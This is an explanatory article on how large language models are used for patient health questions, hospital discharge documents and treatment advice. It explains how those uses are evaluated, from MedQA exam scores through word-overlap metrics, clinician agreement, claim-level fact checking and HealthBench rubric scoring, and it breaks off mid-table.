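# Language Models for Health Answers, Discharge Documents and Treatment Advice, and How They Are Evaluated

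## What are open-ended clinical tasks, and how do they differ from exam questions?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text before it. After training on a very large body of writing, the same program can follow instructions for many different jobs. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on such models. In medicine, people now use them to answer the public's health questions, draft paperwork for patients leaving hospital, and suggest treatments. Discharge paperwork and treatment advice usually start from an electronic health record, the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on each patient. It holds diagnoses, medicines, allergies, test results, and staff notes and letters, often written over many years.

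All three jobs are open-ended tasks, meaning the model answers in free text and many different outputs can be acceptable. Researchers first judged medical models on closed-ended benchmarks. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks with a scoring procedure. A benchmark is closed-ended when the model picks each answer from a given list, as in a multiple-choice exam.

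### MedQA, the first yardstick

The best-known closed-ended benchmark in medicine is MedQA, introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). Its questions come from real and mock medical licensing exams for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, all free to read online. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. Each question has four options, one of them correct.

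One of the sample questions describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain when urinating for three days. A single paragraph mentions his diabetes, a recent holiday on which he had unprotected sex, his temperature and blood pressure, and a urine test that shows white blood cells but a negative culture. The candidate chooses the most likely cause from the organisms that cause chlamydia (the correct answer), tuberculosis and syphilis, and the autoimmune disease lupus. A short written case like this, which stands in for a real patient, is called a vignette. Other MedQA questions describe no patient and test a single fact.

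Exam questions were a natural starting point for researchers. Thousands already existed, each with an answer key, and a score on an exam that doctors must pass was easy to interpret. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, point out that such tests are also easy to standardise, because accuracy is a simple count and no expert has to supervise the marking. They add that the field generally treats a model scoring below 60% on MedQA as unfit for clinical assessment.

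In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of the English questions right, where blind guessing would get 25%. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports later scores of 60.2% for OpenAI's Codex in 2022, 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023, and 94.7% for the best of the models tested in 2026. Even Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model by current standards, scored higher than GPT-4. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues ran the full test set in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86%, with 40 wrong answers out of 1,273. They also flagged 108 questions that may refer to a picture missing from the text, but excluding these raised the top score only to 96.91%.

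Such scores leave little room for improvement on the licensing exam, but the same isn't true of every closed-ended test. On PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of research abstracts, *From Small to Large* reports a best 2026 score of 81.6%, compared with 81.2% for GPT-4 three years earlier. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model still trails human experts. Whether a high exam score predicts good open-ended work is a separate, empirical question.

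### One patient, several tasks

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman has heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. For months she has taken ibuprofen for a sore knee, and ibuprofen makes the body retain salt and water. The hospital stops the ibuprofen and gives her furosemide to remove the fluid through the kidneys. It also starts her on 25 mg a day of spironolactone, which helps in heart failure but can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels, especially in people with weak kidneys, as she has. She goes home after six days, with a blood test due in a week.

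An examiner could turn this into a MedQA-style question. The model would get one tidy paragraph and a choice of four medicines, and would have to pick the one that most likely caused the fluid. It would answer with a letter, which only a scoring script would check against the key. A wrong letter would lose one mark and harm nobody.

**Her question at home.** Nine days later, on a Sunday evening, she tells a chatbot that she has gained two and a half kilos since Thursday and that her shoes are tight, and she asks if the salt could be the cause. The chatbot has only this message to work from unless she has connected her records or it asks her for more. She doesn't mention that she now sleeps propped on three pillows, because she doesn't know it matters. To a doctor, it would suggest fluid in the lungs. She reads the reply herself, and nobody else checks it.

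She most needs the reply to give a disposition, meaning the level of care she should seek, from looking after herself at home to calling an ambulance. Rapid weight gain so soon after a hospital stay for heart failure calls for prompt contact with a clinician, and for emergency care if she is struggling to breathe. A friendly, accurate paragraph about salt that ended by advising her to raise it at next month's appointment would be under-triage, because it would direct her to less urgent care than she needs. The opposite mistake can send someone who could have stayed at home to an emergency department for the night, but it is rarely fatal.

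Connected records would supply some of the missing context, but they would also introduce errors. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that a medicine may stay on a patient's list after the patient has stopped taking it, as might happen with this patient's ibuprofen.

The discharge papers for the day she leaves require a far larger input: six days of notes, drug charts, blood results and scan reports, some of which contradict each other because the plan changed. The output is two documents. The discharge summary goes to her family doctor, and its narrative part, the hospital course summary, describes what happened in hospital for the next clinician. The discharge instructions are for her, and cover her medicines, the warning signs to watch for and her follow-up. A hospital doctor should check both documents against the record before signing.

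A draft can go wrong in several ways, and the terms for them are worth keeping apart:

- An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact in the source that the output leaves out. If the draft lacks the blood test due in a week, perhaps nobody measures her potassium.
- An *inaccuracy* is a fact in the source that the output states wrongly. The record has 25 mg of spironolactone and the draft has 50 mg, or the draft lists ibuprofen among the medicines to continue.
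- A *hallucination* is a statement that nothing in the source supports, such as a normal heart scan when nobody scanned her heart.

Freyer and colleagues warn that unsupported statements and missing information in clinical documents can both affect a patient's later diagnosis or management. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch, since every sentence in the draft may be true and the signing doctor has to notice what is missing. They are also the hardest to define, because a six-day hospital stay produces hundreds of facts, most of which don't belong in a summary, and two competent doctors may disagree about which ones do. Companies do not all use "hallucination" in the sense given here. Freyer and colleagues cite a developer that advertises a model as free of hallucinations but means only that the output always fits the required format.

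**Her next treatment.** Some weeks later she sees a heart specialist, who gives a model her record, perhaps with a transcript of their conversation, and asks it to suggest the next step. The specialist reads and checks the suggestion, and no treatment starts until a clinician prescribes it. Several answers may be defensible. One cardiologist would raise the dose of a drug she already takes, while another would add a new drug first.

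Other answers are indefensible, such as advice to double the spironolactone when her latest blood test shows potassium well above normal. Following it could cause a fatal heart rhythm disturbance, even though the same advice might suit another patient with the same diagnosis. Wang and colleagues built this difference into their set of 2,069 open-ended questions. They mark some answers only as safe or unsafe, such as those on giving codeine to a child or an aminoglycoside antibiotic to a patient with severely reduced kidney function. For matters of judgement, such as adjusting a blood pressure drug in chronic kidney disease, they grade the answer by how completely it controls the risk.

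To score any of these outputs, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is an answer or expert judgement to compare it with. For the exam question, this is the letter in the key. For the Sunday message, it could be the disposition that a panel of doctors agreed on, and for the discharge summary, the record itself or a summary that a doctor wrote. For the treatment advice, it could be a consensus of specialists or whatever her own doctor chose. Her doctor's choice is easier to obtain but is a weaker standard, because her doctor may have chosen badly. McKinney and colleagues note that reference standards vary widely in rigour, and that free text may have no single correct output, so evaluators often have people or other models mark it against several criteria.

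The exam format also removes much of the work. Freyer and colleagues acknowledge that in their own test, someone had already identified the four options, and each question came with the assumption that the information supplied was enough to choose between them. A real record may not contain enough information to decide. McKinney and colleagues add that knowledge tests often capture one moment, whereas care continues over many steps. In the example, the detail about the pillows decides the Sunday case, and it emerges only if somebody asks.

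The boundary between open-ended tasks and exam questions is not sharp. A disposition is a choice from a short list, and Freyer and colleagues observe that medical work often involves selecting among predefined options, for instance when checking a proposed drug against the contraindications in a patient's record. The Sunday message still counts as open-ended because answering it also requires finding out the facts that bear on the choice and wording the reply so that a worried woman of 74 acts on it.

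### How many people use chatbots for health

The largest figures come from OpenAI. Its January 2026 report, *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, put healthcare at more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users sent a healthcare prompt each week, and more than 40 million people did so each day. *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, published the same month, put the number of people asking health and wellness questions at over 230 million a week, and by July the company's figure was more than 300 million. These are OpenAI's own counts, and the category varies slightly between documents, so the rise is only a rough measure of growth.

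According to the January report, seven in ten health conversations also took place outside clinic hours, which OpenAI defined as 8am to 5pm. If messages were spread evenly around the clock, 62.5% would fall outside those hours, so the figure is only modestly higher than an even spread would produce. Still, many people read their answers when their usual clinic is shut.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within the chatbot, where users could connect data from fitness apps and medical records, including lab results, visit summaries and clinical history. OpenAI first opened it to a small group of users, with a waitlist for the rest, and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations still took place outside the separate space. So when OpenAI began the wider release on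 23 July, to logged-in US adults on the web and iOS, it let ChatGPT use the connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission.

Independent surveys give a more sober picture of how common the habit is in the United States:

| Survey | When | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| West Health (2026), with the pollster Gallup | October to December 2025 | 25% have used AI for health information or advice |
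| KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) | published March 2026 | 32% did so in the past year |
| Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* | June 2026 | 34% ever do so, for at least one of eight reasons |

In OpenAI's own survey, included in the January report, three in five adults had used AI tools for their health in the past three months. That is nearly double the share KFF found over a full year, though a shorter period should produce a smaller share. Between a quarter and a third is the safer estimate.

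OpenAI's launch announcement described ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but many people take such questions to chatbots. Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center and found that 25% of Americans use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, 22% to get information about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is a question about disposition.

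Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over. A 74-year-old patient is therefore less likely than most to type the Sunday message herself, but her daughter might type it for her. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare.

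The January report's figures for clinicians are older and come from the American Medical Association. In 2024, 66% of US physicians used AI for at least one purpose, up from 38% the year before. About 21% used it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, and 12% used it for help with a diagnosis.

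## How can a free-text medical answer be scored?

Free text has no answer key, so evaluators compare its wording with a reference text, ask clinicians to rate it, or check its statements one at a time against the patient's record. Each method misses different errors, and the same text can score well on one and badly on another.

### Counting shared words

The cheapest method measures how much wording a text shares with one that a person wrote. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of such measures for automatic summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

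- precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's text
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer tells a patient taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, "Do not stop warfarin before your clinic visit." One model leaves out "Do not", and another rewords the instruction in plainer English.

| Model's sentence | Shared words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
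|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop warfarin before your clinic visit | 6 | 6/6 | 6/8 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Keep taking your blood thinner until we see you | 1 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 0.12 | 0 |

A patient who followed the first sentence could have a stroke, yet it scores seven times as high as the safe one, which shares only the word "your" with the reference. Other ROUGE metrics also score the dangerous sentence higher. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, gives it 0.83 and the safe sentence 0. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and its scores here equal those of ROUGE-1.

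BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures precision over runs of one to four words and then lowers the score of any text shorter than the reference. This is the only penalty the dangerous sentence receives. Published scores are not always comparable, because researchers use the metrics' names loosely. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), for instance, defines ROUGE-1 as recall alone, which would give the dangerous sentence 0.75.

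BERTScore is meant to credit meaning as well as wording. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words used in similar ways close together. BERTScore then pairs each word with its nearest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities, so "blood thinner" can earn credit for "warfarin". But the dangerous sentence still matches the reference almost word for word. Negations, numbers and names are often the most important details in a discharge document, and McKinney and colleagues warn that embedding methods can remain insensitive to them.

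*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this problem on chest X-ray reports. The model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote real reports so that each new version contained either a clinically serious error, such as changing a 3 cm mass to 8 cm, or a harmless difference. Clinicians checked the resulting 400 pairs. Both ROUGE-L and BERTScore wrongly scored the harmful versions higher on average. On a scale of 0 to 100, ROUGE-L averaged 87.9 for harmful versions and 66.0 for harmless ones, while BERTScore averaged 97.3 and 93.0. The ROUGE-L gap was wider for changes to negation, such as "no evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) becoming "pneumothorax is present", with averages of 88.7 for harmful edits and 46.6 for harmless ones.

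The design exaggerates the gap because Li and colleagues deliberately kept more of the surrounding text in the harmful pairs. But a wrong dose or a missing "not" is a small change in an otherwise faithful document, so the test resembles a common kind of clinical error.

Word-overlap scores partly agree with clinicians' judgments across whole sets of outputs. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the outputs identically and 0 when they are unrelated. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* found correlations with physicians' scores of 0.33 for ROUGE-L, 0.36 for BLEU and 0.41 for BERTScore. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) found higher correlations, from 0.53 to 0.56, between overlap scores and clinicians' preferences for reports on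 dental scans. The narrow, repetitive vocabulary of such reports probably helps.

In *RadEval* (2025), ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore had no significant relation to the number of serious errors radiologists counted across X-ray reports pooled from different examinations. Among reports on the same examination, higher BLEU and BERTScore values were associated with fewer serious errors. These results suggest that a developer can use BLEU and BERTScore to roughly compare two versions of a system on the same cases, but not to decide whether a given document is safe.

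Absolute ROUGE and BERTScore values are hard to interpret. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, model-written summaries averaged 0.25 on ROUGE-1 and 0.64 on BERTScore against the physicians' own. Two competent doctors would also choose different words and facts, so a poor summary or a good one in another style could score 0.25. Experienced clinicians still had to judge whether the missing information mattered.

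### Asking clinicians to rate the text

Any clinician would notice the missing "do not", so researchers test automatic methods against expert ratings. Experts usually rate answers on a Likert scale, an ordered set of options such as 1 for very poor to 5 for very good. This is quick, but two doctors may give the same answer different scores. An overall score can also hide a dangerous sentence, since a clear, friendly and mostly correct reply may earn a 4 even if it ends by advising a patient with heart failure to wait a month.

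In a paired comparison, the rater sees two texts about the same case and picks the better one, ideally without knowing who or what wrote each. This removes differences in how people use a rating scale. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) covers 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*, 22 senior physicians evaluated the physician-written and model-written narratives blind. They recorded a preference, rated overall quality, and separately looked for inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations. The separate error counts are necessary because the better of two summaries may still be unsafe.

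Blinding is rarely perfect because models have recognisable styles. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of advice on bone stress injuries, removed each model's characteristic opening and closing phrases before five experts rated the answers.

**Harm scales.** Good rating forms have separate questions for how bad the harm from an error could be and how likely it is. For example, the discharge summary for the 74-year-old patient with heart failure might give the wrong date for an old knee X-ray, which could well confuse someone for a few minutes. It might also leave out the blood test due in a week, which could lead to a fatal heart rhythm but probably won't, because her family doctor may order the test anyway. A single harm rating cannot show how these errors differ, and multiplying severity by likelihood can give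 both the same number.

In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), which introduced Google's Med-PaLM, clinicians assessed answers using a form that covered completeness, possible bias, agreement with the scientific consensus, and the possibility and likelihood of harm. In a hospital deployment described by McKinney and colleagues, physicians reviewed model-written discharge summaries and recorded the type of each error, the severity of the harm it could do and the likelihood of that harm.

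**Structured instruments.** Results can't be combined if every team invents its own rating form. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and found gaps in the reliability and generalisability of their human ratings. It proposed QUEST, named after its five principles: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression, safety, and trust. QUEST also includes a workflow that covers planning the evaluation, settling disagreements and reviewing the scores. It leaves much for users to decide; the bone stress study, for example, derived its own seven rating dimensions from the five principles.

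A narrower instrument, PDSQI-9, rates summaries of health records on nine items, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges, reports that physicians took about ten minutes to rate each summary with it. At that rate, three physicians rating 1,000 summaries each would spend a total of 500 hours, and a developer who changed the model would have to pay for new ratings.

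### How far clinicians agree

A rating is only useful as a reference standard if another qualified person would give much the same one. The simplest check is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but some agreement happens by chance, and when one answer is very common, a lot of it does. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

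A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In this invented example, two doctors judge whether 100 chatbot answers are safe:

| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Doctor A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two doctors agree on 90 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each calls 90% of the answers safe. If they did so at random, both would say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is so far below 0.90 because the doctors agreed on only five of the 15 answers in the table that at least one of them called unsafe.

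Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If the doctors had agreed on 45 safe and 45 unsafe answers, with the same ten disagreements split evenly, kappa would be 0.80. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to a lopsided split. For the table above, AC1 is 0.88, twice the kappa. Readers therefore need to know which statistic a study used. For ordered scales such as severity of harm, weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" more than one between "mild" and "moderate".

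Even careful raters can have low agreement on free text. In a long document, one doctor may miss an error that another finds. If both find it, they may disagree about whether it matters. When a sentence contains three claims but gets a single mark, each rater also has to decide for themselves which claim counts most.

Li and colleagues re-examined an existing set of X-ray reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors in six categories. The average correlation between two radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the category and on how the reports had been selected for the set. For insignificant errors, it was never above 0.33 and was sometimes slightly below zero. An automatic score that closely follows such counts may therefore be reproducing one panel's habits. In the pilot study *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic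 Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, BERTScore followed the experts' ratings better than a model judge (a language model that marks another model's output) did, but the researchers attributed the model judge's poor result partly to the subjectivity of the ratings.

### Checking one claim at a time

Narrower questions reduce this problem. Instead of asking whether a summary is accurate, an evaluator can split it into single claims and look each one up in the record. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automated this for hospital course summaries, in a study that the journal NEJM AI later published. Their system works in four steps:

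1. A language model rewrites the summary as a list of simple claims, each stating one thing about the patient.
2. The model splits the patient's clinical notes into facts in the same way, and the system stores them with their dates and the type of note they came from.
3. For each claim, a search retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions.
4. A model judge compares the claim with those facts, gives a verdict and explains it.

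The verdict is "Supported" if the record backs the whole claim, "Not Supported" if the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it, and "Not Addressed" if the record doesn't mention it. "Not Supported" roughly matches what the previous section called an inaccuracy. A "Not Addressed" claim may be a hallucination or something true that nobody wrote down.

One published example concerns a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found 27 of the 30 claims in his model-written summary supported. One of the other three was that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure and came out soon afterwards. A tired reader could easily miss this error because the claim makes medical sense.

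To test the system, Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. For each patient they used one hospital course written by a doctor and another that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the notes. The same model also split the text into claims and judged them. Three clinicians from a group of 25 gave a verdict on each claim, and the majority verdict became the reference standard. When all three differed, further clinicians decided. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, in August 2026. It has 13,070 statements, compared with 13,290 in the preprint. According to the preprint, the clinicians' work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per verdict.

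In the preprint, VeriFact's best agreement with the reference standard was 92.7%, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the published version. Chung and colleagues suggest that the system checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison is uneven. They measured clinicians against one another and VeriFact against the majority verdict, which is easier to match because voting cancels out many individual errors. The 92.7% is also for whole sentences, whereas the 88.5% is for single claims. On single claims, VeriFact reached 88.8%, practically the same as the clinicians.

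A further difficulty is that the record supported most of what the model wrote, so even a checker that passed every claim would often agree with the clinicians. The hard cases are the claims that somebody doubted:

| Claims and sentences included | Agreement between clinicians | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67% to 89% | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| At least one clinician said "Not Supported" | 31% to 34% | 0.00 to 0.09 |
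| At least one clinician said "Not Addressed" | 31% to 51% | 0.02 to 0.34 |

The ranges cover model-written and doctor-written summaries, split into single claims or whole sentences. Part of the drop is arithmetic, as in the invented table, because selecting only claims that somebody doubted leaves out all the easy agreement on "Supported". Even so, clinicians reading the same notes seldom agreed on which statements were wrong, so the reference standard is least certain for the errors a checker is meant to find.

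VeriFact also did not reliably separate its two negative verdicts, and overused "Not Supported" where clinicians chose "Not Addressed". Merging the two verdicts raised its agreement with clinicians by 10 to 15% on doctor-written summaries. Merging loses little if a hospital only wants suspicious sentences flagged for review, but researchers who want separate rates for hallucinations and inaccuracies have more reason to be cautious.

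The splitting step can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out, and the model matched a test to the wrong condition, claiming that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, found that Google's Gemini extracted highly relevant and correct facts from clinical notes, while Llama-3 extracted fewer and was inconsistent. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, cite up to a 2.6-fold difference between models in the number of facts they extract from a sentence. A rate such as "7% of claims unsupported" therefore depends partly on which model split the text.

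The method also treats the record as true and complete. If an old note still lists ibuprofen among the heart failure patient's medicines, a summary that tells her to continue it may pass as supported. If a doctor adds something the patient said at the bedside, the method may flag it. In the Boston data, doctors knew things that were missing from the available notes, and VeriFact's agreement on single claims in their summaries was only 79.2%, even with the negative verdicts merged.

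### Measuring what is missing

Claim-by-claim checking covers only the claims in the model's text, so it can catch hallucinations but not omissions. If the heart failure patient's summary leaves out her blood test and gets everything else right, every claim passes and the score is 100%. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact does not address omissions.

The reverse check, whether each fact in the record appears in the summary, doesn't solve the problem, because even a good summary leaves out most of those facts. Someone has to decide which facts belong in the summary, preferably before seeing the model's draft.

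Grolleau and colleagues had senior physicians make that decision for 30 patients at Stanford. For each patient, the physicians chose three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis, a change in treatment or an essential follow-up. Ten language models then voted on whether a draft contained each fact and, separately, whether the draft contradicted it. Contradiction rates ranged from 10% to 25% across the systems tested. Omissions were consistently more common, and a test that checked only for false statements would have missed them.

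The researchers also compared the jury of models with seven physicians, who judged 60 summaries written with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. This was a fairer comparison with humans than VeriFact's because the researchers measured each physician against the majority of the other six. On the GPT-4o summaries, the average physician had a kappa of 0.67, and the jury had 0.81 against the full panel. The uncertainty interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.29, so the jury was about as good as one physician and may have been better. The physicians' kappa also shows that they did not fully agree even on yes-or-no questions about one named fact.

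With only three facts per patient, a draft can include all of them and still omit another that matters. The physicians also chose the facts from the original doctor's discharge summary, so the list was unlikely to include anything that doctor had forgotten.

A longer, fixed list reduces the dependence on one person's choice. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used 72 fields for newborns leaving intensive care in India, including when feeding began and how long antibiotics lasted. They counted an omission only if the record had evidence for the field and the summary did not report it. The count was specific enough to guide changes to the prompts, and omissions then fell from 2.48 to 1.81 per patient. But GPT-4o mini both wrote and scored the summaries, and the clinicians who helped design the list did not score them. A fixed list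 also suits newborn care, where summaries follow a template, better than a general ward, where patients have conditions as different as heart failure and a broken hip.

Evaluators need both the list of required content and the claim check, because a draft can improve on one and get worse on the other. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared physician-written and model-written consent documents for targeted drug treatments. The model's documents covered more of the required content but sometimes presented a medically plausible guess as an established fact about the patient.

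An evaluator can decide in advance what a chatbot's reply must contain, even though there may be no record to check the reply against. *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers* sorts each statement in an answer as required, unnecessary, borderline or inappropriate. A statement is inappropriate if it could harm a patient who followed it. In a reply to the heart failure patient's Sunday message, advice to contact a clinician promptly would be required, general facts about salt would be unnecessary, and a suggestion to wait for next month's appointment would be inappropriate. Rubric benchmarks build on this idea by assigning points to each item, which a model judge usually awards.

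## What do rubric benchmarks measure, and can a language model do the marking?

A rubric benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a rubric that lists criteria and the points for each. Models can therefore answer in free text and still receive comparable scores. Each score depends on which criteria doctors chose for the rubric and how accurately the judge applies them.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released the best-known rubric benchmark, HealthBench, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The conversations are simulated, and the users in them include both clinicians and the public. Some conversations came from language models, and others from people trying to make a model fail.

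The model under test writes a reply, and a judge decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. With about ten criteria per conversation, a full run requires some 50,000 verdicts. Clinicians in the VeriFact study needed two and a half minutes per verdict. At that rate, marking each model would take 2,000 hours, so OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 as the judge.

The UK AI Security Institute maintains a working copy of the test. Its documentation, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, lists seven themes:

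| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits the advice to local care and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Handles ambiguous symptoms or unsettled evidence |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Matches the reader's level of knowledge |
| Context seeking | 594 | Notices missing information and asks for it |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognises an emergency and directs the user to care |
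| Health data tasks | 477 | Drafts clinical documents or works with health data |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives the right amount of detail |

Each criterion also belongs to one of five "axes", the qualities that the physicians wanted to reward. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness for 16%, communication quality for 8% and instruction following for 4%. A HealthBench score therefore mostly measures how much of the content physicians wanted appears in the reply, and whether it is correct. Clear wording counts for much less, although it may affect whether a patient acts on the advice.

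Criteria that describe faults carry negative points. The score for one answer is:

score = points for every criterion met, including negative points ÷ all the positive points available

Suppose physicians had written four criteria for the heart failure patient's Sunday message about her weight gain and tight shoes. Three chatbots reply:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
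| Tells her to contact a clinician now, and to seek emergency care if she is short of breath | +7 | met | met | met |
| Asks about her breathing, including when she lies down | +5 | | met | |
| Explains that sudden weight gain can mean fluid is building up | +3 | met | met | |
| Tells her to double her spironolactone until the swelling goes | −6 | | met | |
| **Points earned, out of 15** | | 10 | 9 | 7 |
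| **Score** | | 67% | 60% | 47% |

Reply B's advice on spironolactone could kill her, but its marks on other criteria offset that error. It scores only seven points below Reply A and well above Reply C, which is short and safe.

A penalty of −15 would bring Reply B down to zero, so a reply's score depends heavily on the points physicians choose. But the penalty would barely change the final result, because HealthBench averages the scores of all 5,000 conversations, and a drop from 100% to zero on one of them lowers the average by 0.02 percentage points. Measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice requires a separate count of the negative criteria it met.

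A single reply can score below zero, but the final average cannot, because the scoring procedure raises any negative average to zero. This may explain one of the results in OpenAI's own charts, where GPT-4o has exactly 0.0 on HealthBench Hard:

| Model | All 5,000 conversations | Hard (1,000) | Consensus (3,671) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
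| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

The Consensus version uses only criteria for 34 important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. GPT-4o already scored 88.7 on it, so most of the later progress on the full test came from criteria specific to one conversation. Those criteria may be harder, but it is also least certain that a second physician would agree with them.

Physicians who wrote their own replies without AI scored 13%, according to Inspect Evals. That is too low to be a plausible measure of their medical competence. A doctor who writes four sensible sentences will miss many of the completeness criteria, however good the advice is.

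HealthBench has also become much less useful for comparing new models. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran it on eight models, from the older Grok 4.3 to GPT-6 Astra, and their scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. *InclusionMed* dropped HealthBench from its index, which left the index with no benchmark designed mainly around patients and the public.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI published *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a harder test based on the work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Physicians wrote the conversations while using ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubrics over three phases. The researchers then chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates so that tasks difficult for recent OpenAI models were about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool.

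Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that 236 tasks are requests for advice about a patient's care, 147 concern medical research and 142 involve writing or documentation. In 191 of the 525 tasks (36%), the physician was deliberately trying to make the model fail. For example, a physician might request a translation of a patient leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea with a fever, which can be harmful. Even an accurate translation would be a bad answer if it didn't include a warning.

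OpenAI also asked physicians to answer every task in their own specialty, with unlimited time and access to the web but no AI. They scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI had favoured tasks that were hard for its models, which should have helped the physicians. But the format may have hurt them, since a busy specialist seldom writes answers as exhaustive as a rubric.

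Long answers can meet more criteria, so the scoring penalizes length. It subtracts 0.00294 points on the 100-point scale for every character beyond 2,000. An answer of 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, loses 8.8 points.

Scores have risen slowly since the release. LLM Reference's public leaderboard, *HealthBench Professional*, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 in July 2026, under OpenAI's scoring method. In *InclusionMed*'s own runs, published in November, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 in each of five types of work, so its overall score must be at least that high. The other nine leading models in the comparison mostly did worse.

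*InclusionMed* also shows where models lose points. The medians below are for its ten highest-ranked models:

| Type of task in HealthBench Professional | Median score |
|---|---|
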